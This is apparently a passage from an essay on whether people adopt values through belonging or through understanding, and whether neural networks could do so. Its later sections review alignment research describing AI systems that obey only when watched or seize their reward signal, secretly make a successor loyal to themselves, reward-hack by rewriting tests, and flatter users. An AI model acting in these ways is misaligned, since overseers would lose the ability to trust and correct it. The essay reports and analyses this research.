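Embarrassment in front of others can't be the whole explanation. In an older experiment by the psychologist Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader describe, people answered anonymously whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of the 50 who had seen a unanimous group agree that it may, 58 per cent agreed too, compared with 19 per cent of the 40 who judged alone. Group membership also matters. Capuano and Chekroun list a repeat of Asch's experiment in which political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more to a majority from their own group than to a majority of outsiders. That result would be expected under both the belonging view and the trust view.

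In a small experiment, reported in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) asked 58 people for their opinion on a local political issue. Some then read information that contradicted their opinion, and 8 per cent of them changed their minds. Others discussed the issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, and 38 per cent of them changed their minds. The wish to belong may not explain the whole difference, because people in a discussion also hear reasons and can ask about the ones they don't follow. But a group can have a lasting effect even without discussion. Mallinson and Hatemi cite work by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had met a group that unanimously opposed them.

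### A party's word against the policy itself

Researchers can also vary what people are told about their political party's view of a policy while keeping the policy the same. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen gave 79 strongly partisan American students an invented news report about a welfare scheme. One version of the scheme paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition, while the other paid $250 a month and stopped after a year and a half. The report said either that nearly all Democrats in the House of Representatives supported the scheme and few Republicans did, or the reverse.

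Liberals rated the welfare scheme 5.46 out of 7 on average when told that Democrats supported it and 3.15 when told that Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 with Democratic support. Neither group's ratings depended overall on whether the scheme was generous or harsh. In a second study, liberals who heard nothing about the parties preferred the generous scheme, by 4.75 to 3.31. Those told which party backed each scheme preferred a harsh Democratic scheme to a generous Republican one, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as the others.

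In an additional study, 29 liberals gave anonymous answers in sealed envelopes, and support for the generous scheme still fell from 5.20 to 4.07 if they had read that Democrats opposed it, so they weren't just showing loyalty in public. Students in all the studies also didn't notice their party's influence. They said that the details of the policy and their own philosophy of government had shaped their opinion far more than their party had. Religious converts and former radicals may understand the causes of their own change of heart no better.

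Cohen's own explanation resembles the trust view. He argues that people trust fellow party members to share their values, so they use the party's verdict to judge what kind of policy they are looking at. In his last study, 49 liberals read about a job-training programme. Those who learned that Democrats opposed it read the report as thoroughly as the others and remembered as much of it, but they pictured a harsher programme, offering menial work instead of good jobs. The students also wrote editorials, which they believed would go to policy makers. Among those who heard nothing about the parties, 76 per cent wrote in favour of the programme, while 71 per cent of those who heard that Democrats opposed it wrote against it.

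So the party's position changed people's opinions and behaviour, at least for the length of a session, but it isn't clear that it changed their values. A liberal who rejects a programme because she thinks it forces poor people into menial work is applying a concern for the poor that she already had. Cohen found that the party's position also affected which moral considerations people saw in the programme. But liberals tend to care about both self-reliance and relief for the needy, and may only have shifted their emphasis between them.

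Later research found that party loyalty doesn't stop people from being persuaded by arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some of the Americans who read them also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The study found that knowing this didn't meaningfully reduce the messages' effect on people's support for a policy. Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, writes that people treated the leader's position and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence". Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the results and confirmed them.

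The two sets of findings are compatible, because a leader's position can have a large effect on opinion while an argument has a small effect of its own. Cohen's students also had to judge for themselves whether a scheme was any good, and a party's verdict is a convenient shortcut. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague in which people relied less on their party when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. If people followed their party only to belong, clear information shouldn't have weakened the party's influence.

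### Left out, then let in

Psychologists often use a computer game called Cyberball to test whether people who have just been excluded are especially open to a new group. Participants believe they are tossing a ball with other people online, but the program controls the other players, who stop passing to them after a few throws. People excluded in this way report a weaker sense of belonging and lower self-esteem.

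Bäck, Bäck and colleagues (2018), in *The Quest for Significance*, used a version of the game with 71 people. According to *How social exclusion makes radicalism flourish*, a review of such experiments by Pfundmair, Wood and colleagues (2024), everyone ignored the participants in the first of two rounds, and one player included them in the second. That player then asked them to fill in a questionnaire about his group, a radical left-wing organization with a positive view of immigration. Participants high in rejection sensitivity, a tendency to expect rejection anxiously and overreact to it, moved further towards the group's opinions than those low in it.

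Renström, Bäck and Knapton (2020), in *Exploring a pathway to radicalization*, found much the same in four studies of 1,493 people in total. In two of them, excluded participants wrote a profile for a mock social network and received only one "like". The person who had given it then asked them to take a survey about his political group, whose events had sometimes ended in violence. Excluded participants who were sensitive to rejection were more willing to identify with the group and to demonstrate or donate money for it. Only the smallest study, with 40 people, found that exclusion affected participants in general.

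This is good evidence for the belonging view, because the group accepted these people without first persuading them by argument, and those most sensitive to rejection responded most strongly. However, in the first three of Renström and colleagues' studies, participants already shared the group's broad politics, whether left-wing or right-wing. The experiments therefore mostly strengthened an existing commitment. The researchers measured that commitment soon after the rejection and did not check whether it lasted through a month without contact from the group.

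It is also uncertain that a need to belong was responsible. Pfundmair and colleagues point out that these designs combine exclusion with a new offer of acceptance, which makes the effect of exclusion itself hard to isolate. In an experiment by Pfundmair that involved no such offer, excluded people became more willing to destroy property on behalf of the Animal Liberation Front. In the statistical analysis, a lost sense of control accounted for this change. Another study in the review found that exclusion makes people easier to persuade whether the arguments are good or bad, which would be strange if the merit of the arguments persuaded them.

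*Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018) came closer to studying values. The researchers surveyed 535 young Moroccan men around Barcelona and scanned the brains of 38 who had said they would take part in or help with violence for jihadist causes. To identify each man's sacred values, they asked whether he would give up particular values for benefits such as a better economy for his community. The values included strict Islamic law in Muslim countries and the Palestinian right of return. Before the scan, the men rated their willingness to fight and die at 4.69 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.33 for the others.

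Half the men then played Cyberball with three players who had Spanish names and faces and threw them the ball twice in 30 throws. The other half received a fair share of throws. Afterwards the excluded men were more willing to fight and die for the values that had not been sacred to them. A frontal brain region that had responded more to sacred values now also responded more to these values. Their willingness to fight for sacred values didn't change, although it had room to rise.

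Pretus and colleagues conclude that exclusion may help make values sacred, but their most direct test provides little evidence for this. They offered the same trade-offs again for each man's six non-sacred values. Among the 27 men with usable answers, those who had been excluded refused to trade 1.54 of the six on average, and the others refused to trade 1.25. That difference could easily be due to chance. Exclusion changed what the men said they would do for a value, but it did not clearly make the value sacred to them. The men were also defending their own community's values after outsiders had excluded them, which is different from adopting the values of people who have welcomed them.

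Rejection can strengthen an existing loyalty in other settings too. Pfundmair and colleagues describe experiments in which other students turned participants down as chat partners. Participants who felt fused with a group then endorsed more extreme acts on its behalf, even if members of that group had rejected them. In *The abortion divide*, Knapton, Renström and Lindén (2022) surveyed more than 500 Americans whose views on abortion either matched or opposed the majority in their state. Those in the minority felt more excluded and were more willing to take radical action for their side. The researchers couldn't assign people to states at random, so the comparison is weak evidence about causes. Still, many people keep their views while living among neighbours who disagree with them.

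### Reasons without much company

Peter Singer admitted that many people understand a moral argument and carry on as before, and he later helped test how many do. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read one article, could watch a related video, and had one 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant.

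Afterwards 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said about their diet. The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity.

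This is some of the best evidence that an argument can change what people do, but the change is modest. Purchases containing meat fell by roughly a seventh. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, found a similar fall, from 51 to 42 per cent, though it did not randomly assign students to the comparison group.

A longer experiment suggests that changes of this size can last. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, randomly assigned students to hear a 50-minute talk on how meat affects the climate and health. The talk reduced their meat purchases by 5.6 percentage points, and the effect showed no sign of fading over three years. Students who attend one talk together hardly form a group, so a wish to please each other probably doesn't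 explain what they bought two years later.

The philosophy students did discuss the article with classmates, and some may have picked up a sense of what thoughtful people were supposed to eat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer say it is unclear which part of the teaching worked. It is also unclear whether anyone gained a new value. The article, by the philosopher James Rachels, starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Most students presumably accepted that already and learned that it applied to what they ate, which Kelman would have called internalization.

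Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, tested whether giving people a reason for a task makes them take it up as their own. They gave 192 students the dull task of pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a computer screen. The researchers varied whether they gave a reason for the task, whether they acknowledged that it was boring, and whether they worded the instructions as a choice or an order. They then left the students free to continue or do something else.

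Students who had received at least two of these three forms of support kept at the task longer than those who had received one or none. Among these better-supported students, those who persisted longer also tended to say that the task was useful and that they had chosen to do it. With less support, students who persisted didn't tend to say this, and Deci and colleagues thought they were acting out of inner pressure, such as guilt. So a reason seems to work better when it comes with some respect for the listener. But acknowledging someone's boredom is a small social kindness, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of understanding. It also measured only several minutes of pressing a key, which may not show how people adopt the values they live by.

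Experiments with AI systems go further in removing other people from the conversation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model then answered that evidence over three rounds of written conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was no higher two months later. A wish to please the chatbot during the conversation would not explain why the change lasted.

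In *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions to find out what had caused the effect. It largely disappeared only when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert and others that they were talking to an AI. The conversations reduced belief by similar amounts in both groups. If a wish for a person's approval had mattered much, the supposed human should have been more persuasive.

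An argument's content can persuade people without giving them an accurate understanding. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a model argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. It raised belief about as much as a model arguing against them lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made its case for the conspiracies much less persuasive, so true arguments did have some advantage.

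All these conversations concerned matters of fact, such as who was behind an attack, and somebody who stops believing in a plot has not changed what they care about. Political opinions are closer to values, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change such opinions among nearly 77,000 people in Britain. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, they report that models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with information, and that more than a third of the effect remained a month later. But someone can change their mind about a tax because they have new beliefs about what it would do, so even this is not evidence that facts and arguments change what people value.

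### People who may care less about approval

If people adopt values out of a need to belong, those with a weaker need should adopt them less readily, or for other reasons. Some psychologists have thought that autistic people have a weaker need to belong. In *The social motivation theory of autism*, Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012) proposed that autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early childhood, and that this causes many of their difficulties with other people.

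Studies of conformity give the theory some support. Yafai, Verrier and Reidy (2014), in *Social conformity and autism spectrum disorder*, gave a version of Asch's task to 15 autistic children and 15 others of similar age and ability. On some trials, they misled the children about which line most people had chosen. The autistic children were much less likely to go along with the supposed majority. But Bowler and Worley (1994), in *Susceptibility to Social Influence in Adults with Asperger's Syndrome*, found no reliable difference between autistic adults and others. Both studies were small and concerned answers about lines.

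Reputation may also matter less to autistic people. In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011) asked adults to decide whether to give real money to charity, sometimes with an observer in the room. People without autism gave more when observed, but autistic adults did not. Both groups did better on a test of attention when watched, so the autistic adults had noticed the observer.

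Giving the same amount in public and in private is close to what adopting a value requires. Hu, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, offered people money, both in public and in private, on the condition that a bad cause also benefited. Autistic participants were much more likely than others to refuse. People who care less about being seen to do right can evidently have firm values. This is hard to reconcile with a belonging view in which values need continuing approval, but easier to reconcile with one in which approval matters only at the start. These adults had grown up in families, and the experiments can't show how they came to think it wrong to profit from a bad cause.

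Imitation studies are a little closer to how people learn such things. Most children copy an adult's pointless actions, such as tapping the lid of a box before opening it to get a toy, even if they can see that the tapping does nothing. They may do this because they want to be like the adult or to share the activity. In *Children with autism do not overimitate*, Marsh, Pearson and colleagues (2013) found that autistic children copied the useful steps and got the toy out, but copied the pointless ones less often than other children did. However, in *Over-imitation in children with autism and Down syndrome*, Nielsen and Hudry (2010) had seen autistic children copy pointless actions. A child might also leave out the tapping because she hasn't noticed that the adult thinks it matters, and then the difference would come from how well she understands the adult, not how much she wants to be liked.

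Jaswal and Akhtar (2019) object to the underlying assumption that autistic people lack social interest. In *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, they examine four behaviours that observers often take as signs of indifference: making little eye contact, rarely pointing things out to others, moving repetitively, and echoing other people's words. Each has other explanations. Some autistic people say that eye contact is painful or makes it harder to listen, and echoing a phrase can be an attempt to join a conversation. Many autistic people say they strongly want friends. Jaswal and Akhtar add that people who think an autistic child is uninterested may stop approaching her, which leaves her fewer chances to show that they are wrong.

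Their objection applies to the experiments as well as to everyday impressions. An autistic man who gives the same amount to charity whether or not a stranger is watching may not guess what the stranger thinks of him, or may not care about a stranger's opinion. He may still long for company and be devoted to the few people he is close to. He could have learned from them that giving is good.

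## Whether neural networks have anything that does the work of belonging

Unlike neural networks, even people who care little what strangers think of them grew up among other people, so human cases may be a poor guide to what a neural network will come to value.

The argument from people to networks runs as follows:

1. People who come to understand others' values often adopt them.
2. So in a mind without separate parts for knowing and wanting, understanding tends to leak into caring.
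3. Neural networks are minds of this kind, and they understand human values.
4. So networks will tend to care about human values.

This section calls the tendency in the second premise "leakage." An old-fashioned chess program couldn't have it, because it might store its openings in one file and its goal, checkmate, in another, so adding openings would never change the goal. A neural network has no such separate files. Developers train it by adjusting a huge set of numbers, and both what it knows and how it acts depend on those numbers, so training it to recognize honesty might also change how honestly it behaves.

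The objection is that the second premise follows only if understanding caused the changes described in the first. The student in the religious house had both evening classes and shared dinners. If the dinners changed her rather than the classes, her case is not evidence of leakage, and a network trained on text has had only the equivalent of the classes.

It is also unclear whether people have the kind of mind the argument needs, one that doesn't separate wanting from knowing. Steven Byrnes thinks the human brain has a reward function, a set of innate drives, distinct from what a person learns about the world, that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry. If so, part of what people want is separate from what they know. A defender of the argument could reply that if understanding changes what people care about despite this separation, it should do so more easily in a mind without it.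 But this reply again assumes that understanding caused the change.

Even if the objection succeeds, networks might come to care about human values for other reasons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one that doesn't depend on converts. Developers begin by training a language model on a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn early what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean. Carlsmith grants that a model could know this without being motivated by it, but thinks having the concepts so early makes them more likely to shape its motives. By contrast, evolution couldn't make people care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had that concept.

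This is a more modest claim than leakage. Understanding a value gives later training a target, but that training still has to make the model care about it. Carlsmith also thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange to us if we really understood them.

### Three kinds of machine

If networks have some substitute for belonging, the human cases could still be relevant, though not because of leakage. Byrnes has proposed that the brain has a signal, Approval Reward, that makes real or imagined approval feel good. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he says that whether future AI will have Approval Reward depends on how people build it.

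Language models learn largely by imitating human writing, and most of the people who wrote it cared about approval. Byrnes therefore isn't surprised that the models behave to some extent as if they cared about approval too. Some people find this reassuring, but pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence. But of all current networks, language models have the best claim to understand human values, so the argument from people to networks depends heavily on this case.

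A reinforcement-learning agent learns from a reward that its programmers define. Byrnes expects future AI to be of roughly this kind, and thinks it will have no Approval Reward unless somebody deliberately writes it into the code. Nobody yet knows how to do that, because researchers haven't fully worked out how Approval Reward works in people, and an AI would not grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner, which kept going to the green square after its caregiver had left, fits this view, since it had a lasting substitute for approval only because they wrote one into its equation.

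An ideal utility maximizer is a theoretical agent that always chooses whatever best achieves the outcomes it prefers. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward doesn't fit this model at all, because such an agent would judge its own desires by whether they help achieve those outcomes. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep wanting that, because the desire makes a cure more likely. People, by contrast, often want to have a desire because their friends would admire it. The student might notice a growing wish to fast and be glad of it. A utility maximizer that began to value fasting would have less effort to spare for curing cancer, so it could understand the housemates perfectly and still have a reason to avoid becoming like them.

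### Obeying rules and taking pride in them

Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would acquire something like a "desire to be noticed following the rules", rather than become proud of following them as people do. The button has to be secret because a robot that knew about it would come to want it pressed, and might eventually seize it.

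*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) explains the problem. A "behaviorist" reward depends only on what is visible from outside, as almost all rewards in AI research do. With such a reward, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying.

For example, suppose a robot gains 1 point whenever it breaks a rule but loses 5 if its owner sees, and the owner is watching nine times out of ten. Breaking the rule is then worth:

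- 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average, if the robot can't tell whether the owner is watching
- 1 − 5 = −4, if it can tell that the owner is watching
- 1, if it can tell that the owner is away

If a robot can tell when its owner is watching, it learns to obey only then, which is what Kelman called compliance. Otherwise, it learns to obey all the time.

Approval Reward is different because it also responds to imagined reactions, even when nobody is watching. If the robot lost 2 points by imagining its owner's reaction, breaking the rule in private would earn it 1 − 2 = −1 points, so it would obey.

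Building in such a signal might not be enough. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that people can see what birds like without caring whether birds approve of them, and a very capable AI might regard people in the same way. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers the opposite danger, that an AI might want admiration so much that it would brainwash people to get it. But he notes that people can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and wanting to be worthy of a cartoon character's approval gives nobody a reason to brainwash one. An AI with this kind of motive would be safer, but its behaviour would depend heavily on whom it admired.

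### Ratings as a kind of approval

Developers already train language models on something like approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two answers they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. One reader told Byrnes that this is "basically pure Approval Reward training", and that overdoing it can cause sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The reader added that a model doesn't automatically keep the approval-seeking it picked up from human writing when developers train it further for other purposes.

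Byrnes replied that he more or less agreed. Yet in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* he had classed human feedback as a behaviorist reward, since the reward model scores only the text that the language model produces. The two positions are compatible because the raters do express approval, but it reaches the network through the network's visible behavior, as the robot's reward does.

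The reward model resembles the part of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner that predicted the caregiver's rewards. The learner kept that part after the caregiver left and continued to receive rewards from it. A language model, however, normally receives no more scores after training, but it still keeps the habits that approval produced.

This differs from a need to belong, which makes people seek company when they lack it. Ratings could still have some of the same effect on a network's values that belonging has on a person's. An adult whose parents praised honesty may stay honest without wanting more praise. But if the raters couldn't tell honest answers from convincing ones, they would have rewarded both, and the network might have learned a lasting habit of sounding honest instead of being honest.

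### Learning what a group punishes

In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), Gillian Hadfield argues that developers should stop trying to extract people's values and store them in a model. Norms change, as they did with mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic, and differ between groups. She wants AI to be "normatively competent", meaning able to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what is acceptable there, as a human newcomer can. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also calls for agents that understand and adapt to social norms.

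Hadfield's laboratory is studying whether AI agents that join a simulated community learn its norms better when a prompt directs their attention to what other members punish. Some of the norms are "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, so a newcomer couldn't guess them by asking what would be useful. An outsider might call the student's fast a silly rule.

She illustrates normative competence with a robot that has learned to carry boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because its training never included one. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, because the worker can imagine having to pay for it, being fired, getting a bad reputation, or not being invited to a party.

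The worker in this example needs predictive understanding and also has to care about the consequences. A robot that could foresee every complaint would still break the vase if complaints had no consequences for it. Hadfield mentions one consequence that wouldn't depend on a wish for acceptance. If the law let people sue AI agents directly, as they can sue corporations, a court could seize an agent's assets. She leaves it to people to decide separately whether AI should help shape the norms, for example by voting or sitting on juries.

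Hadfield's approach has influenced research plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a proposal by Hadfield and colleagues for institutions that would give guidance on which AI behaviour is acceptable.

Researchers disagree about whether sanctions alone could make AI agents follow norms. *Institutional AI* (2026) observes that human institutions also rely on moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation, but argues that institutions for AI agents should work only through explicit, verifiable mechanisms. Byrnes thinks human institutions work because about 99 per cent of people take pride in following norms and punishing those who break them, and he calls it a "pipe dream" to invent rules that would enforce themselves without such people. If he is right, AI agents need to care about norms in some way, not just predict punishments.

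### When models give way to a group

Language models often give way to a majority, so they might already have something like a wish to fit in. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, told each of six models that it was attending a meeting of 20 people to choose a fruit to display in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference, such as an apple, and said colleagues favoured a banana. There was no right answer, and the researchers varied whether the ballot was named or secret.

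When four colleagues disagreed with them, four of the six models gave way more often if votes were named rather than anonymous. Naming the votes had little effect on GPT-5.1, but it gave way much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Five models gave way more when their colleagues had inspected the room's wall colour and lighting. The models therefore showed signs of both normative and informational influence, in Deutsch and Gerard's terms.

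A wish for acceptance would explain the difference between votes in named and secret ballots, but so would imitation. The prompt described an office meeting and gave the model its "private preference". An employee in such a meeting might well go along with colleagues, and a model that had learned from human writing how people usually act there could cast the same vote without wanting anything.

Bito et al. also measured how one model's internal activity shifted when they changed the sentence about the ballot and when they changed the sentence about what the colleagues knew. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two shifts pointed in different directions. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different mechanisms. But the sentences mean different things, so they would probably have affected the model's activity differently even if neither had changed its vote.

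Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 models questions with correct answers and showed them seven other participants all giving the same wrong answer. These participants were sometimes labelled as members of the model's own group and sometimes as outsiders. The groups were AI and human, different model families, or simply Blue and Green. The table shows how often the models abandoned their own answer for the majority's wrong one, alongside figures the researchers quote from a 1990 experiment on people.

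| Majority giving the wrong answer | People | Models answering at once | Models reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Models that answered immediately showed a weaker form of the human pattern. Models assigned to Blue followed a wrong Green majority only 4.2 per cent of the time. The pattern is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence, because the labels Blue and Green carried no information about who was right.

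A wish to fit in doesn't explain the results well either. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut people's conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent, presumably in part because it is easier to disagree when someone else already has. Soffer and colleagues found that an ally from the model's own group made almost no difference when the majority also came from that group. When an outsider gave the correct answer instead, the models followed their own group's wrong answer more often, 21.4 per cent of the time.

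Reasoning before answering halved the models' conformity when no group was mentioned, and removed most of the effect of group labels. This suggests the conformity is a shallow habit, since someone who badly wanted to be accepted would probably still want that after some thought. But reasoning may just make models rely less on others in general. Soffer and colleagues cite another study in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a majority's correct answer.

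Other results look more like the use of evidence. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models readily adopted an answer close to their own but hardly ever one that was far from it. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 50 per cent, and treats the group's support for another answer as doubling the odds in that answer's favour. The odds of the group's answer against its own would then be:

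- 0.40 / 0.50 × 2 = 1.6, if it had given the group's answer 40 per cent
- 0.02 / 0.50 × 2 = 0.08, if it had given the group's answer 2 per cent

It should switch in the first case and not in the second, even if it has no wish to please anyone. But ten participants often had no more influence than five, although ten independent witnesses should be more convincing. The models might have treated the participants as repeating one another, or they might not have been weighing evidence at all.

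In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one model's conformity fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent as the majority shrank from six agents to three. The total number of agents stayed the same, so a smaller majority also meant more disagreement. Another model conformed more in one test when the majority shrank from six to five. Given these varied results, a single motive is unlikely to explain conformity in every model.

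Sycophancy towards users may be a better candidate for a substitute for belonging, because human raters can reward it directly. Soffer and colleagues distinguish it from their own results, because the other participants in their experiment never interacted with the model. They cite research in which reasoning increased sycophancy, although it reduced conformity to a wrong majority. Their models followed wrong human majorities 11.8 per cent of the time, not significantly less than when no group was mentioned. Training that rewards deference to people might explain this, but the models may also have assumed that unlabelled participants were human.

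Neither the fruit votes nor the test questions can show whether a model has taken on anyone's values. The researchers changed only the text that the models read, so the next conversation would begin with the same network. The dinners, by contrast, still affected the student when she prayed alone. A network can change in a lasting way like that only if something changes its weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training. Training on human ratings does change them, so those ratings are a better candidate for the role that belonging plays in people than anything that happens in a simulated meeting.

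## Whether networks adopt values they have only read about

Training on human ratings changes a network's weights, but so does training on plain text, where nobody approves or disapproves of what the network does. Researchers can therefore give a network, unlike a student, thousands of descriptions of a value without any social contact, and see how it behaves afterwards.

### How reading can change behaviour

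A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the token that actually came next. If p is the probability the model gave to that token, then:

loss = −ln p

A probability of 0.1 means a loss of about 2.3. If the model later gives the same token a probability of 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7.

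Suppose the training text includes a story in which a manager tells an AI system to hide a fault, and the system reports it. Training on the story makes the model more likely to predict "reports" there. Later, a user tells the model that it is an AI assistant and that a manager wants a fault hidden. The model also produces its answer by predicting what comes next, so the weights that changed to fit the story may make it more likely to report the fault. The model would then be using the same weights to describe the behavior and to act, and it would have changed without a group to join.

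This needn't happen, because a large network can also store a fact that affects its answers only when somebody asks about it.

Developers train models in stages. Pretraining uses a large, general collection of text, and midtraining uses a smaller and more carefully chosen one. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and usually some reinforcement learning.

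Language models can predict human moral judgments fairly well before post-training begins, though their direct answers don't always show it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four pretrained models on everyday moral questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. When asked directly, one of the four did little better than chance. The researchers then used an algorithm that searches for the answers that are most consistent with one another according to the model, and all four matched human judgments at least 81 per cent of the time.

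### Stories about well-behaved machines

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI. They trained small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. About 1 per cent of one model's text was extra documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well, while a similar share of another model's text was about AI systems that behave badly. The documents were written as news articles, lectures, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI had avoided the alternative.

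The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of situations. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. In situations that matched the added documents, an ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. The model trained on stories of good behaviour chose it 9 per cent of the time, and the model trained on stories of bad behaviour 51 per cent.

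A reader of the researchers' forum post, *Alignment Pretraining*, guessed that much of the effect arose because the test questions closely resembled the documents. Tice and colleagues had partly guarded against this by writing no documents for 1,503 of the questions. On these, the stories of good behaviour still cut bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent, while the stories of bad behaviour made no difference. But these questions had the same two-option format as the others, and choosing an option from a list is very different from acting.

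Post-training weakened the effect without removing it. The rate of bad choices for the model trained on the good stories rose to about 13 per cent. When a prompt also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rate was 9 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one after post-training.

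OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar puzzle. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of the good-AI documents, another on 230,000 of the bad-AI documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and on some tests both copies trained on them did better than the third. On tasks where the model acted on its own, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly.

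The bad-AI documents did not make behaviour worse in all these settings, as they should have if models simply took on the values they read about. OpenAI suggests that documents of either sort may make misbehaviour more salient to the model, so that it learns good conduct more easily in later training.

Hu, Wright and colleagues found a clearer effect in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by rewriting a test so that any answer passes. The researchers wrote one set of documents claiming that Claude, Anthropic's model, often does this and another claiming that it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. The largest model's rate of reward hacking was 4.7 per cent before this training, 9.1 per cent after training on the first set and 3.5 per cent after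 training on the second. Realistic post-training removed almost all of the worst effects, though some milder ones remained.

With the second set, the model cheated less, but the share of its answers that included reasoning about how to gain reward rose from 0.5 to 2.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents said that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn reward. The model seems to have picked up both the good conduct and this motive for it, a combination we would call compliance in a person.

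### Describing a value and displaying it

A text can describe a value by saying that someone holds it and perhaps why ("The members fast to learn self-control"), or display it by showing someone act on it, such as a member turning down lunch. Training on displays teaches a model to produce the behaviour directly, so any change may be imitation. A change after training on descriptions alone is better evidence of leakage, because the model has to go from information about the value to acting on it.

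The documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment contained only descriptions, so description alone can have some effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how robust such effects are. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. The clerks have a charter with rules for choosing a crew, such as favouring qualified crews that have had fewer voyages that year. The charter does not mention price. The researchers trained one model on documents about clerks who follow the charter and another on documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crew.

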